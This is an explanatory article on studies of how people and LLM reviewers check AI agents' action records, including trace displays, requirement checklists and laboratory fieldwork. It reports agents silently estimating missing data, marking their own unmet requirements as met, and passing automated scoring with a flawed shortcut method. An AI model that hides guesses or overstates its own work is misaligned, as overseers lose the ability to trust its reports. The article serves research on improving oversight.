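Many agents show a record of their actions so that people can check how the agents reached a result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on how to display this record for an agent that uses websites to answer questions and run errands. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

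In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which listed every action with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent didn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

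The researchers then tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a written summary with links to the evidence. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest tickets. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with its own questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so the differences may have come from the questions.

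When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One participant thought they would have followed a similar process themselves. This shortcut of judging an answer by the agent's process can expose a bad plan, but not a good plan that the agent carried out badly. For example, an agent might visit the right website and open the right page, but copy the wrong price.

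For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was uncertain, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four with the full record alone and four with the specification added.

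| | Full record alone | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from accepting two more right answers than they did when they saw only the full record. The specification therefore didn't help participants catch more errors. It may have helped them catch errors faster, but the study was too small to be sure. The rise in misplaced confidence was larger, but its confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

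Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks caused some of the extra confidence. They added the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. The ticks are therefore much like a passing check, but weaker because they rely on the agent's assessment of its own work. Participants could also search the web, and some redid the whole task, which may have hidden a benefit of the display for people with less time.

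The list of assumptions may still be useful. In the first study, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed. Checking the agent's arithmetic would not have revealed that assumption.

More detailed records had a different effect on AI reviewers in Chen, Zheng and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026), which tested five language models. The models reviewed restaurant recommendations and could always see the evidence against a wrong one. They caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however detailed the accompanying record was. But when the evidence did not name the restaurant it described, the most detailed records raised the share of correct recommendations the models rejected from 39% to 60%. Three of the five models accounted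 for most of the increase. The study did not test people, so it does not show whether they would react the same way.

### The right result by the wrong method

Agents sometimes reach an acceptable result by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do routine analysis. In one task, an agent had data from videos of fruit flies walking while a small light went on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies.

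The agent's final figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so the automatic scoring marked them as correct. The researchers had to read through the agent's work to find that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the average, but the same method would have given a wrong answer with a faster or slower fly.

The biologists found this error by reading the agent's process, whereas reading the process had reassured the people who reviewed the web agent's answers. The biologists could compare the process with a definite standard, because their laboratory always calculates a figure for each fly before averaging. The web agent's reviewers mostly asked whether the steps seemed sensible, and using a typical fly might well seem sensible to someone who had never analysed such data.

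Few people can read everything an agent does. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to identify the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Passi and Singh recommend that developers make transparency "actionable, not exhaustive" by picking out the few cues that would help a person recognise a failure in time to act.

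One of the biologists had found such a cue in another task, where the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Before looking at the labels, the biologist plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, something had already gone wrong. The check takes seconds and requires knowledge of flies but not of the agent.

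It can miss one kind of error, which the same biologist pointed out. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame of the video. The program still runs without errors, the legs still alternate and the plot looks normal. To catch the mistake, someone has to suspect it and compare a label with the exact frame it belongs to, much as a reviewer of the billing program had to think of trying a refund.
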